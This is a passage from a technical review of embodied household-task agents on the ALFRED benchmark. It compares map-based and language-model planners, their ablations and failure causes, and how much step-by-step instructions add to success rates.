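| Both | 40.7% | 40.2% | 43.22% | 55.05% |

With perfect vision, HLSM's gap between seen and unseen rooms shrinks from 11.3 points to 0.5. The parts that learned subtasks and standing positions from trajectories didn't change, so poorer vision in unseen rooms must have caused most of the gap. This is good evidence that learning from demonstrations doesn't in itself make an agent worse in unseen rooms, at least when the agent learns decisions on a map and leaves individual movements to a planner.

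With perfect vision, FILM scores 12 points higher in unseen rooms than in seen ones, so the four unseen validation rooms must be easier for it for reasons other than vision. Using its own vision lowers its score by about 19 points in seen rooms and 35 in unseen ones. FILM's vision therefore works much worse in new rooms, but the rooms being easier offsets much of the difference. Its nearly equal scores on the seen and unseen test sets may have a similar explanation, since the unseen test set has only eight rooms, but there are no results with perfect vision on that set to check this.

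Even with perfect vision for both, FILM beats HLSM by about 15 points in unseen rooms and 2.5 in seen ones. Some of this gap could come from dropping the trajectories, but FILM also has a search network, a finer map and fixed templates. Isolating the effect of the trajectories would require comparing two copies of FILM that differ only in whether demonstrations trained the movement policy, and neither team did this. On the available evidence, the map and better vision account for most of the gain in unseen rooms. The main benefit of dropping trajectories was that FILM needed less trajectory data to reach this performance.

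### Where FILM fails

True distances alone add 10.6 points to FILM's success in unseen validation rooms and true outlines alone add 9.3, but together they add 35. The agent needs both because it must recognise a knife and know how far away it is to put it in the right place on the map. Adding correct task types and arguments to perfect vision raises success further, to 62.48%.

Min and colleagues sorted FILM's failures in unseen validation rooms by cause. They counted each failed episode once, under the earliest stage that went wrong.

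| Cause | Share of FILM's failures |
|---|---|
| Agent didn't find the object | 26.07% |
| Language classifiers made a mistake | 24.54% |
| Object was inside a closed container | 16.16% |
| Collisions | 11.00% |
| Handling command failed | 8.54% |
| Other | 13.69% |

The closed containers show a limit of the templates. FILM fixes its list of subtasks before the agent has seen the room, so if the knife turns out to be in a drawer, FILM cannot add "open the drawer" to the list.

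Longer tasks aren't necessarily harder for FILM. Heating an object and putting it somewhere usually takes three more subtasks than just putting it somewhere, yet in unseen validation rooms FILM completes 23.02% of the heating tasks and 16.03% of the shorter ones. Min and colleagues conclude that success depends largely on the first pickup, and therefore on how easy the object is to find in that kind of room.

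The search network, which should help with this, has a modest effect. In unseen test rooms, FILM's success rate was 24.46% with the network and 22.56% with random search destinations. Min and colleagues retrained the network four times from different random starting points and got between 23.48% and 25.51%, so the benefit is probably real.

The network's effect is also uneven across task types. On the unseen validation tasks that involve cleaning, it raised success from 14.16% to 33.63%. In the one large kitchen in those tasks, the sink looks flat from a distance and the vision network rarely detects it, so a prediction that sends the agent towards the counter helps. On all other task types, success fell from 20.16% to 17.94%.

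### Prompter: physical limits and a language model for the search

Prompter (Inoue and Ohashi, 2022) keeps FILM's language classifiers and vision design but changes the search and the movement program. Its reported success rate, when given only the goal, was 47.95% in seen test rooms and 41.53% in unseen ones.

For the search, they replaced FILM's trained network with queries to GPT-Neo, a pretrained language model. To find out whether a fork is likely to be in a sink, they have the model score a sentence that ends roughly "I might find a fork in a sink", after showing it ten examples of such sentences. They repeat this for 24 kinds of landmark and average over 20 runs, with the landmarks and examples in a different order each time. Prompter then combines the scores with the map:

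P(object at x) = Σ P(object near landmark) × P(landmark at x)

The sum runs over all landmarks. If the model gives a knife a probability of 0.2 near a countertop and 0.01 near an armchair, a spot mapped as countertop scores twenty times as high as one mapped as armchair.

This removes one of FILM's requirements, a record of the true locations of objects. A simulator provides these locations automatically, but collecting them in real homes takes a lot of work. To search for a new kind of object, a user only has to add its name. Inoue and Ohashi still had to choose the landmarks, the prepositions and the wording of the query by hand.

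The language model did about as well as the trained network on the unseen validation tasks, though random search wasn't far behind.

| How Prompter searches | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random destinations | 48.21% |
| Language-model queries | 50.18% |
| FILM's trained network | 50.67% |

With 821 episodes, chance can easily move a success rate by one or two points, so these results are little evidence that any of the three methods is better than the others. Inoue and Ohashi suggest that the rooms are too small for a poor search to matter much. ALFRED's simulator loads one room at a time, and most objects lie within a few metres of each other. In a whole house, knowing that forks are usually in the kitchen should help much more.

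Most of Prompter's gain comes from a much simpler change, enlarging every obstacle on the map by 20 cm instead of the 10 cm used in FILM. ALFRED's agent has a radius of about 20 cm, so with the larger margin the planner can treat the agent as a point and still find routes that its body fits through. With the smaller margin, FILM planned routes through gaps that were too narrow. When Inoue and Ohashi put the 10 cm margin into Prompter, success in unseen validation rooms dropped from 50.18% to 28.87%.

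Prompter also corrects for the camera's height of 1.6 metres when it checks whether an object is within reach, and it keeps the agent half a metre away from anything it is about to open so that the door doesn't hit the agent. Removing either adjustment lowers the score by about two points.

Collisions caused 11.00% of FILM's failures and 0.24% of Prompter's. This drop seems too small to explain the 21-point loss from the narrower margin. Perhaps many collisions counted toward the limit of ten failed actions in episodes whose failures Min and colleagues attributed to other causes.

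An agent trained on enough trajectories might learn to keep its distance from tables because the expert always does. Inoue and Ohashi argue against learning this from trajectories because it ties the policy to one robot body. Prompter's users can adapt it to a wider robot by changing a number.

Prompter still has the weaknesses it inherited from FILM. Language errors cause 32.89% of its failures, and objects in closed containers cause another 13.03%. With perfect vision and language, it completes 80.02% of the unseen validation tasks. People complete 91% of the test tasks in unseen rooms.

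### ALFRED since 2022

In late 2021, FILM's 24.46% was the best score in unseen rooms for an agent given only the goal. Deitke and colleagues reported that agents had reached 36% by October 2022 and that the leading ones all built maps. Prompter came out within weeks of that report.

Later agents have mostly tried to make the rigid parts of this design more flexible. Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *RePlan-Bot* that the 8 × 8 search grid is too coarse for small or hidden objects. In their agent, a language model names a likely kind of container, such as a cabinet, and the agent checks each cabinet on its map in turn. The language model also checks the list of subtasks before the agent starts, and can add a missing one such as "open the cabinet". If the agent later spends too long on a subtask, the model revises the list, for example by replacing a cup with a mug that the agent has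 already seen. A small network, trained on images from recorded runs, replaces any planned movement that seems likely to fail.

Success on these tasks may partly reflect how regular the tasks are. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a simple script on ALFWorld, a text-game version of ALFRED's household tasks. The script visits places in a fixed order, based on how often objects turned up there in the training set, and checks only whether the target is present. It solved every unseen game. ALFWorld leaves out seeing and steering, where FILM loses most of its points, so the result doesn't carry over to ALFRED as a whole. But it does suggest that the order of subtasks and the places to look are regular enough in these tasks for a few templates and some statistics to cover them, which is unlikely to be true in real households.

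*ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, April 2026) reported success rates of 61.24% in seen rooms and 56.04% in unseen ones when the agent was given only the goal. The agent still uses FILM's language module and a fixed route planner, and it explores at random until it detects its target. Its main advance is a vision network that builds a lasting three-dimensional memory of the room without estimating depth. Qian and colleagues trained that network on images and labels from ALFRED's expert trajectories, so the method does use demonstrations, but to teach the agent what a room looks like.

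## How much step-by-step instructions improve performance

Several teams have tested an agent on ALFRED both with the goal alone and with step-by-step instructions added. The table gives each agent's success rates in unseen test rooms and its gain in percentage points. The last column gives the agent's gain in seen test rooms.

| Agent | Goal alone | Goal and steps | Gain | Gain in seen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
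| HiTUT | 11.12% | 13.87% | 2.75 | 7.64 |
| FILM | 24.46% | 26.49% | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| LGS-RPA | 27.80% | 35.41% | 7.61 | 7.04 |
| Prompter | 41.53% | 45.32% | 3.79 | 3.22 |
| CAPEAM | 40.42% | 43.17% | 2.75 | 3.97 |
| RePlan-Bot | 44.79% | 47.61% | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| ESCAPE | 56.04% | 60.79% | 4.75 | 3.85 |

HiTUT, the agent without a map, comes from Zhang and Chai (2021), *Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring*. The 10.23% that Blukis and colleagues quote for its goal-only version is a validation score. LGS-RPA is an agent by Michael Murray and Maya Cakmak. CAPEAM, which remembers where it has moved objects, comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Context-Aware Planning and Environment-Aware Memory for Instruction Following Embodied Agents*. Its row shows the results Gong and colleagues got when they ran it as the starting point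 for RePlan-Bot.

Every agent did better with the steps, typically by about 3 points, which is a modest gain for the amount of text they add. In the training set, a goal has about 10 words, and the steps add nearly seven sentences of about 12 words each (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021, *Are you doing what I say?*).

Published scores vary enough to change some of these gains. Min and colleagues report 26.49% for FILM with steps, but several later papers quote 27.80%, which would raise its gain to 3.34 points. Kim and colleagues tested CAPEAM and found a gain of 2.42 points when the agent planned its own subtasks and 4.12 when it used FILM's templates. The table omits HLSM because Kim and colleagues list its two published scores as results without and with steps, while Blukis and colleagues present the higher score as a goal-only result.

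### Could the gains be chance?

For an agent that succeeds 45% of the time, the standard error of a score on 1,529 episodes is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,529) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

The difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a single gain of 2.8 points could easily be luck. The two runs use the same episodes, which should reduce that error, but the episodes are not independent of each other. Zhang and Chai count only 488 demonstrations behind the 1,529 unseen test episodes, all from eight rooms. If an agent either succeeded on every wording of a demonstration or failed on all of them, the standard error of one score would be 2.3 points.

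The consistency across agents is better evidence. All seven improved with step-by-step instructions. If the instructions had no effect and the agents were independent, this would happen only once in 128 times. The agents are not fully independent, though, because Prompter and ESCAPE use FILM's language module, RePlan-Bot builds on CAPEAM, and all seven were tested in the same eight rooms.

Min and colleagues also retrained FILM's search network four times and tested each version with and without step-by-step instructions. Including the original network, the five gains from the instructions range from 1.4 to 2.5 points, so chance variation in training the search network is unlikely to explain the improvement. The gain could still differ in other rooms. In the four unseen validation rooms, the instructions raised FILM's success by only half a point, from 20.10% to 20.61%.

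The gain is probably real, then, but small compared with the effect of other design choices. Gong and colleagues removed parts of RePlan-Bot one at a time while still giving it the steps. In unseen test rooms, its score fell by 2.87 points without the language model that checks and revises the subtask list, 2.41 without the network that corrects risky movements, and 1.70 without the search that checks likely containers one by one. Removing the steps lowers the score by 2.82 points, about as much as removing one of these parts.

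### The earliest test

Shridhar and colleagues had already varied the language instructions when they released ALFRED. Their agent was a single network trained to imitate the planner's actions, and they compared four versions of it on the test tasks.

| Language given to the agent | Success, seen | Success, unseen | Conditions met, seen | Conditions met, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
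| Goal only | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Steps only | 2.7% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Goal and steps | 2.1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 7.1% |

In seen rooms, the goal alone barely improved this network's performance, and adding the goal to the steps didn't help. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the network didn't use the goal to plan. In unseen rooms, 0.5% is about eight episodes, so the test provides very little evidence about the value of steps there. The agent also met 6.6% of the conditions in unseen rooms without any language, by handling familiar objects.

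Step-by-step instructions look essential in these results, at least in seen rooms, because the network couldn't infer the stages of a task from the goal alone. Later agents could, and they scored far higher with only the goal than this network ever did with both the goal and the instructions.

### The writers had watched the expert

To collect the instructions, Shridhar and colleagues showed online workers a video of the planner's demonstration, with coloured bars marking its subtasks. The workers wrote one sentence for each subtask, as if instructing a "smart robot", and then a goal that summed up the whole task. Each demonstration had three descriptions, which other workers compared without seeing the video. If a majority found that one didn't match the others, the team replaced it. Typical mistakes were "egg" for "potato" or "left" for "right".

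The writers therefore knew where the apple was before the robot moved, which way the robot was facing, and which route the planner had taken. Because they wrote a sentence for each subtask, their instructions also show the number and order of the stages. Someone asking for a heated apple may know where the microwave is, but probably not where someone else in the household left the apple or which way the robot is facing. ALFRED tests steps from unusually well-informed writers, and ordinary users' steps would probably contain less useful route information.

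However, some of this information doesn't help agents score better on ALFRED. An agent told to heat "the apple by the gold plate" can usually heat a different apple and still succeed. Inoue and Ohashi point out that most ALFRED tasks don't penalise FILM and Prompter for ignoring colours and locations. Ignoring these details could matter a lot in a home where one of two mugs belongs to a guest.

Five people did 20 tasks each in unseen rooms and succeeded at 91% of them. They all had the full descriptions, and no group had only the goals, so the result doesn't show how much the steps help.

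### Where the information gets lost

FILM appends the steps to the goal and passes the combined text to its language classifiers, which still produce only a task type and four arguments. An instruction like "Turn around and go to the kitchen island" therefore can't affect the agent's route. The steps help only when they correct a mistake about the task, for example by making clear that "warm up" means using the microwave.

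This suggests a simple model. Let p be the share of episodes in which the language module produces the right subtask list, and let s be the success rate when the list is right. If a wrong list always leads to failure, then

success rate = p × s.

Steps that pass only through the language module can raise p but not s, so they should increase success by the same proportion in every agent with that module, however good its vision and movement are. Step-by-step instructions raise FILM's success rate by 8.3% relative to its goal-only value, Prompter's by 9.1% and ESCAPE's by 8.5%. The scores are noisy, so such close agreement must be partly luck, and FILM's increase in unseen validation rooms was only 2.5%. Still, the model would explain why ESCAPE gains over twice as many percentage points as FILM from the same language module. ESCAPE's better vision lets it complete more of the tasks it has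 understood.

The model also limits how much step-by-step instructions can help. When Inoue and Ohashi gave Prompter the correct task types and arguments, its success rate in unseen validation rooms rose from 50.18% to 58.83%. Even perfect instructions could therefore add at most 8.65 points through the language module. Prompter gained 3.79 points in the test rooms, a little under half of that limit.

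Path lengths are another way to check whether agents used the route information. If they did, their successful runs should become more direct. The path-weighted success rate divided by the unweighted rate is a rough measure of this directness.

| Agent | Goal alone | Goal and steps |
|---|---|---|
| HiTUT | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| FILM | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LGS-RPA | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Prompter | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CAPEAM | 0.48 | 0.47 |

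The step-by-step instructions describe an efficient route to every object, but they hardly changed how directly the agents moved. The additional tasks agents completed with the instructions could have been harder, which might hide a small improvement in directness, but a large one should still be visible.

In HiTUT and RePlan-Bot, the steps can influence the agent in more ways. HiTUT predicts its subtasks from the goal and uses the steps only to choose individual movements and handling commands, the reverse of what FILM does. RePlan-Bot gives the steps to the language model that checks the subtask list and to the one that guesses which kind of container holds a missing object, so a step that mentions a cabinet could send the agent to the cabinets. Yet HiTUT gains 2.75 points and RePlan-Bot 2.82, much like the rest, so passing the steps to more parts of an agent doesn't seem to be enough to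 produce a larger gain.

LGS-RPA is the exception, with a gain of 7.61 points. Kim and colleagues consider comparisons with it unfair because its developers used human help to collect extra data on recovering from failed interactions. But the extra data more obviously affects its overall score than its gain from step-by-step instructions. The gain is probably larger because LGS-RPA looks for objects near landmarks, which ALFRED's steps mention frequently. No one has tested this by removing only the landmarks from its instructions.

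### How much of a plan the goal already contains

*Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (Jansen, 2020) measured how much of an ALFRED plan can be predicted from the goal sentence. Jansen fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 7,793 pairs of goals and subtask sequences, such as "go to the fridge, pick up the lettuce, slice the lettuce". He tested it on 7,571 other pairs. The model received no images. He counted a prediction as correct only if every command and object matched the planner's sequence in order, though he accepted partial matches between names, such as "lamp" for "desk lamp".

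GPT-2 got the whole sequence right in 26% of cases. The first command usually sends the agent to the first object's location, which is rarely stated in the goal. When that command was not scored, the figure rose to 58%. GPT-2 got individual actions such as "pick up" or "heat" right about 91% of the time.

The 58% probably understates how often the plans would have worked, because some of the rejected sequences contained a harmless extra action or had independent stages in a different order. But Jansen drew his test pairs from ALFRED's training set, so the test didn't cover unfamiliar rooms. It also didn't measure whether an agent could carry out the plans.

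Of the 100 failed predictions he examined, 45 had a wrong location and only 4 had a wrong object. (A prediction could have several errors.) Steps would help most with the locations, which FILM's classifiers discard. In another 17 cases, the goal didn't match the objects in the demonstration, and in 13 it left out part of the task. One worker had written "turn on a light" for a task that also required fetching an object to examine under it. Steps can supply the missing part even if the agent ignores the route, and this may account for much of the gain in FILM and Prompter.

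Zhang and Chai found that planning had little effect on HiTUT's success. Its success rate in unseen validation rooms rose from 12.4% to 14.0% when they gave it the correct subtasks, and to 57.9% when they gave it the correct movements. When they removed the written instructions from the inputs for predicting actions, next-action accuracy fell by only 1–2%. They suspect that ALFRED's tasks are so regular that a network can often predict the next action from the previous ones.

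### Failures that words cannot prevent

An instruction like "Pick up the salt shaker by the stove" doesn't help an agent whose vision network fails to detect the salt shaker. According to Inoue and Ohashi, Prompter has particular trouble detecting small objects like this, and large ones such as refrigerators when it is too close to them.

Perfect vision added 35 points to FILM's success in unseen validation rooms, compared with half a point from step-by-step instructions. It added almost 20 points for Prompter. When HiTUT was given the correct subtasks, movements and handling commands, it completed 80.5% of the unseen validation tasks. Giving it the correct object outlines as well raised that to 99.4%, so nearly all the remaining failures came from marking the wrong pixels.

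Retrying also helped HiTUT more than the steps did. If it fails to pick up a mug, it goes back to the "go to the mug" subtask and tries another sequence of movements, on the assumption that it didn't get close enough. Allowing up to eight retries raised its success rate on the unseen validation tasks from 5.2% to 16.2%, although its routes became longer. Zhang and Chai describe this as a shift from following instructions to exploring.

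### Do agents follow the steps?

A higher success rate doesn't prove that an agent followed the steps. In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang and colleagues checked, for each action, whether the sentence to which the network gave the most weight was the one the expert was carrying out at that point. They tested Shridhar and colleagues' network and MOCA, a later agent without a map.

| Share of actions with the right sentence | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
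|---|---|---|
| Chance | 29% | 33% |
| Shridhar and colleagues' network | 59% | 35% |
| MOCA | 45% | 44% |

In unseen rooms, Shridhar and colleagues' network was barely better than chance at picking the relevant sentence. MOCA was also close to chance in unseen rooms, at 35%, on a second measure based on how strongly each word influenced the prediction. In seen rooms, MOCA completes far more tasks than the older network, even though it matches sentences to actions less well.

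Chiang and colleagues then gave MOCA a counter to track the current sentence and trained it with the correct positions. Its success rate rose from 19.2% to 19.5% in seen validation rooms and from 3.8% to 3.9% in unseen ones. They call this promising, but the gain is only two or three more successful episodes in seen rooms and about one in unseen rooms.

In *ALFRED-L*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) removed all the step-by-step instructions and retrained several agents from scratch on the goals alone. No agent's success rate fell by more than 6.7% in relative terms. HiTUT lost about 0.8 percentage points in unseen validation rooms, compared with 2.2 in Zhang and Chai's own test, and about 1.1 points in seen rooms, compared with 6.8.

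The difference probably comes from training. Zhang and Chai trained HiTUT with step-by-step instructions and withheld them only in the test, so the agent had learned to rely on instructions it no longer received. Their comparison helps predict what happens when a user doesn't write the steps, but it overstates how much steps add for an agent designed to work without them. This partly explains HiTUT's large gain in seen rooms in the first table.

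Shridhar and colleagues found that their network's success in seen validation rooms fell from 2.4% to 0.1%, or from about 20 successful episodes to one, when it was given only the goal. Akula and colleagues found almost no loss for the same network in those rooms. The drop is too large to put down to chance, so either the two teams set up their goal-only versions differently or one of the results is wrong.

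Akula and colleagues interpret the small losses as evidence that agents exploit visual patterns instead of language. They argue that a goal alone shouldn't be enough when an object might be in another room. But every ALFRED task takes place in a single room, so completing one without step-by-step instructions is weak evidence that an agent relies on visual patterns instead of language.

Their other test is more convincing. They added a final instruction to go back to a place the agent had already visited, such as the stove. The training instructions contain the word "back" almost 10,000 times, so the wording was familiar. The table gives success rates in seen validation rooms for the original tasks and for tasks with one return step.

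| Agent | Original task | With one "go back" step |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic Transformer with extra demonstrations | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Episodic Transformer | 31.5% | 2.6% |
| HiTUT | 25.2% | 2.4% |
| MOCA | 19.1% | 0.5% |

Even the remaining successes came from cases where the agent's original finishing point was already close enough to the new one. The agents had learned ALFRED's usual pattern of ending a task by handling an object, and they didn't adapt when the instructions departed from it. The Episodic Transformer with extra demonstrations did somewhat better, so more varied training may help.

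Akula and colleagues didn't test agents that build maps, such as FILM. FILM would fail too, because none of its seven templates ends with walking back to the stove. Its map would contain the stove, but the program that plans the route would never receive the instruction.

Zhang and Chai argue that performing a task and following instructions are different objectives that need separate measures. ALFRED's success rate counts an agent as successful if it gets the apple hot and onto the counter, regardless of how closely it followed the steps. But someone who tells a robot to go round the table because a child is playing on the other side also cares about the route.

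### When the route is the task

In navigation, researchers usually study route instructions and goal descriptions in separate benchmarks. Room-to-Room (R2R), released in 2018, gives an agent a written route through a scan of a real building and tests whether it stops near the end. REVERIE, released in 2020, uses similar buildings but gives only a short description of a distant object, such as a cushion in an upstairs bedroom. The agent must find the right room and then identify the object.

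*ZeroVLN* (2026) uses a general vision-language model, without fine-tuning it for navigation, to follow route instructions. In one example, the instruction was "Go through closest doorway. Walk towards tub, then go into room with toilet." The agent headed first for the closest doorway and later for the toilet, turning right along the way. It travelled 11.55 metres, about 30% more than the shortest path, and stopped 2.76 metres from the end point, within the usual 3-metre limit in navigation benchmarks.

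Another example comes from RxR, a benchmark with longer route descriptions. The agent had to leave a washroom, pass through one bedroom, enter another, go to the foot of the bed and turn sharply left into a room with white shelves. It used the foot of the bed as an intermediate target and cited the shelves when it decided to stop. In these examples, a current model used landmarks from the instructions one after another, which the ALFRED agents hardly seemed to do. The examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often the agent manages this.

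Movement in R2R is also simpler. Chiang and colleagues explain that its simulator represents a building as a network of fixed points, and the agent moves from one to the next. "Go through the doorway" may then require only one choice, whereas an ALFRED agent has to make a series of turns and 25 cm steps without hitting anything. Shridhar and colleagues note that networks like theirs did well on navigation benchmarks. Min and colleagues report that the best agents reached 61% success in unseen R2R buildings by 2019, while Shridhar and colleagues' network completed under 1% of ALFRED's unseen tasks.

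Even in R2R, agents don't always need to combine the route instructions with what they see to succeed. Jansen cites a 2019 study by Jesse Thomason and colleagues in which agents that received only images or only language often did nearly as well as agents that received both.

A clean test of what route instructions add would send the same agent to the same places, once with a route and once with only a description of the destination. For the toilet example, "go to the room with the toilet" might work almost as well as the route. For the room with white shelves, an agent without directions might have to search every bedroom in the building, so the route should help much more there than in ALFRED's single rooms. Comparing success on R2R and REVERIE doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because REVERIE also requires the agent to identify an object. Removing the route from an R2R task wouldn't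 give a fair comparison either, because the route is often the only description of the destination, whereas the goal in ALFRED still defines the task without the steps.

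## Language models that write the steps themselves

Much of the information in step-by-step instructions is common knowledge, such as that a microwave heats food. Large language models learn much of this knowledge from text, so since 2022 researchers have used them to break the goal into subtasks.

SayCan, an early planner of this kind by Michael Ahn and colleagues, chose each step from a list of everything the robot could do, such as "pick up the apple", instead of writing a plan. A language model rated how useful each item was for the goal, a second estimate rated how likely it was to work, and the robot carried out the item with the best combined rating. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) tested SayCan on ALFRED and had to give it every object in the room in advance so that it could make its list. SayCan needed 22 queries to the language model per task.

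LLM-Planner prompts GPT-3 to write the whole plan, which takes about seven queries per task. The prompt explains the task, lists eight permitted actions, gives nine example goals with correct plans, and ends with the new goal. GPT-3 continues with a list such as "navigate to potato, pick up potato, navigate to microwave". With step-by-step instructions in the prompt, LLM-Planner completed 15.36% of the unseen validation tasks and SayCan completed 9.88%.

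A small language model picks the nine examples from a pool of 100, choosing those whose instructions are most similar to the new instruction. A plan for cooking an egg, for example, is more useful for cooking a potato than a plan for cleaning a plate. When Song and colleagues picked the examples at random, the share of correct plans fell from 40.59% to 17.48%.

### When a subtask fails

GPT-3 writes the first plan without any observations of the room, so the plan may send the agent to look for a potato that is shut in the fridge. If an action fails or a subtask takes too long, LLM-Planner queries GPT-3 again, adding the completed subtasks and the objects the agent has detected to the prompt. If the list includes a fridge, GPT-3 can send the agent to look inside it. When the agent was given only the goal, replanning raised success in unseen test rooms from 11.58% to 13.41%.

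A list of objects often doesn't explain a failure. If the agent can't put a pan in the fridge because the door is closed, the list still contains a pan and a fridge. *Socratic Planner* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the camera image from the moment of failure to GPT-4o, a model that accepts images. If the agent has detected the target object and the action looks possible, it treats the failure as a controller error and tries again. Otherwise GPT-4o describes what went wrong and how to fix it, and the planner revises the remaining subtasks. In one example, the agent was supposed to pick up a desk lamp. GPT-4o judged the lamp too heavy to lift, so the planner changed the subtask to switching it on where it stood.

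FLARE, from Kim, Kim and Choi's *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning For Learning Embodied Agents*, repairs plans without querying the language model again. It is designed for cases where the instruction and the object detector use different names for the same object, such as "couch" and "sofa". When the agent can't find an object, FLARE replaces it in the plan with the detected object whose name is closest in meaning. Because it can only change object names, it can't add a missing step such as opening a cabinet.

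In *HELPER-X*, GPT-4 writes the plan as a short Python program made of functions such as pickup(X). After a failed action, GPT-4 plans again using feedback from a model that compares images with text. A variant for a related benchmark can also ask a question when it can't locate an object, which raised success by 2.48 points. Someone would then need to give directions only when the agent got stuck.

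Replanning with Shin and colleagues' visual check added 5.37 points in seen validation rooms but only 0.72 in unseen test rooms, a gain that could be due to chance. The way their planner writes its first plan mattered more. GPT-4o first writes questions and answers about the task's subtasks, their order and the objects they need, then uses them to write the plan. Without replanning, this raised success on the unseen validation tasks from 9.00% to 14.62%. Asking the model to "think step by step" instead gave 7.67%.

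### AtomTree: split the goal or act

AtomTree, the planner by Zhai and colleagues, doesn't write a full plan at the start. It builds a tree with the goal at the top, and at each node a language model, DeepSeek-V3, makes one decision:

y ~ π(y | s, g, m)

Here g is the current subtask, s is the object in the agent's hand plus the names of the objects in view, and m is the memory. The decision y is either an ordered list of smaller subtasks, which become new nodes, or a single action for the controller. Suppose the subtask is to slice a tomato. If the agent is standing in front of the tomato with a knife, the model can choose "slice" immediately. If the agent's hand is empty, the model can split the subtask into finding a knife, picking it up and going to the tomato.

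The memory is a short text that lists the names of all objects seen so far and the history of actions with their results. An entry such as "Find (Apple): 0" means that the search for an apple failed. The list of objects helps the model interpret vague descriptions. For example, an instruction may mention a "white table", which is not a category the agent can use. If the only table the agent has seen is a dining table, the model can choose that.

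Zhai and colleagues use the task of putting a washed lettuce in the fridge to show why the history matters. They give only the first split and the move to the fridge. The other rows in this table are plausible steps added to complete the run.

| Current subtask | In hand | Actions in memory | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a washed lettuce in the fridge | Nothing | None | Split: wash the lettuce, put the washed lettuce in the fridge |
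| Wash the lettuce | Nothing | None | Split: find it, pick it up, clean it |
| Find the lettuce | Nothing | None | Act: find |
| Pick up the lettuce | Nothing | Found | Act: pick up |
| Clean the lettuce | Lettuce | Found, picked up | Act: clean |
| Put the washed lettuce in the fridge | Lettuce | Found, picked up, cleaned | Split: go to the fridge, open it, put the lettuce in |
| Go to the fridge | Lettuce | Found, picked up, cleaned | Act: navigate to fridge |

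In the second-to-last decision, the agent is holding a lettuce and has been told to put "the washed lettuce" in the fridge. The lettuce has the same name whether or not it is clean, but the model can use the history to determine that the washing is done. Without the history, the model may split the subtask into washing and placing again, and the agent can end up washing the lettuce repeatedly.

If an action fails or takes too long, AtomTree goes back to the parent node and asks the model for a new decision, using the updated memory. The new decision replaces the whole branch below that node. Suppose the agent has to go to an apple and its search fails, but the memory now includes a cabinet. The model can replace the failed search with "open the cabinet" followed by a second search, whereas repeating only the search would fail again.

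Zhai and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using the same language model throughout. The first row is for a planner that chooses one action at a time, with no record of earlier ones.

| Planner | Success, seen validation | Success, unseen validation |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 15.24% | 14.01% |
| With splitting | 27.20% | 24.73% |
| With splitting and memory | 38.78% | 40.19% |
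| With splitting, memory and backtracking | 40.98% | 42.39% |

In unseen rooms, splitting adds 10.7 points, memory adds 15.5 and backtracking adds 2.2. These figures may depend on the order of the additions, and no row tests memory without splitting. That combination might do well, because a planner clearly works worse if it can't remember washing the lettuce. AtomTree also needs memory partly because each of its queries contains one subtask and not the rest of the tree.

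### How much labelled data the planners need

The next table compares planners given only the goal. The second column counts the labelled ALFRED examples available to the planner, not the data used to train the agent's vision. In *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024), language models write the plan, summarise what the agent sees and choose among ready-made skills.

| Agent | Labelled examples for planning | Language model | Success, unseen test rooms |
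|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | About 21,000 | None for planning in prompts | 43.69% |
| LLM-Planner | 100 | GPT-3 | 13.41% |
| FLARE | 100 | GPT-4 | 32.57% |
| OPEx | 70 | GPT-4 | 41.27% |
| Socratic Planner | 0 | GPT-4o | 13.47% |
| AtomTree | 0 | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.20% |

AtomTree comes within 2.5 points of CAPEAM without any labelled plans. When Gong and colleagues ran CAPEAM themselves, it scored 40.42%, slightly below AtomTree. Conventional planners complete very few tasks when trained on so little data. After Song and colleagues retrained the planners of HLSM and FILM on the same 100 examples, the two systems completed 0.61% and 0.20% of the unseen test tasks, even with step-by-step instructions.

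The systems in the table differ in more than their planning method. LLM-Planner and Socratic Planner both use HLSM's controller. HLSM itself, with its planner trained on the full dataset, reached at most 20.27%, so a planner attached to its vision and controller probably can't get near 40%, however good the plans are. AtomTree's lead of almost 28 points over Socratic Planner therefore overstates the value of the tree. The ablation, which kept the language model fixed, is better evidence of the tree's value.

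The choice of language model also makes a big difference. With the same 100 examples, FLARE completed 13.73% of the unseen test tasks using LLaMA2, 18.05% using Vicuna, 25.38% using GPT-3.5 and 32.57% using GPT-4. LLM-Planner's low score may be due more to GPT-3 and HLSM's controller than to its way of planning.

Methods that use no labelled examples still give the model guidance, which someone has to write once for the whole benchmark. Shin and colleagues' prompt explains ALFRED's kinds of subtasks and the rules of the simulator. AtomTree's prompt contains general rules and a few examples of the expected format, and its action list includes "heat", "clean" and "cool" as single actions.

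Knowledge of this kind doesn't transfer well even between similar benchmarks. TEACh uses the same simulator and commands as ALFRED, but its instructions are conversations and its tasks differ. The *HELPER-X* report tested an earlier version of the agent on ALFRED with a prompt and examples written for TEACh. The agent completed 27.5% of unseen validation tasks, compared with 34.4% when the prompt and its seven examples came from ALFRED.

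### Planning errors in longer tasks

A planner has more chances to make a mistake in a longer task. *Hindsight Planner* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of putting a warmed apple in the fridge, which takes 12 subtasks. If the planner gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right with probability 0.9¹², or 28%. With three subtasks, the probability is 73%.

They address this by including recoveries among the examples. They let the planner make mistakes in the training rooms, then have a language model complete each failed plan. In one case, the planner put a washed pan on the coffee machine and left the tap running. The repaired plan turns off the tap, picks up the pan and takes it to the table. One copy of the planner receives correct examples, another receives repaired ones, and a third model chooses between their proposals. With few labelled examples and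 HLSM's controller, this agent completed 18.77% of the unseen test tasks, about 5 percentage points more than LLM-Planner.

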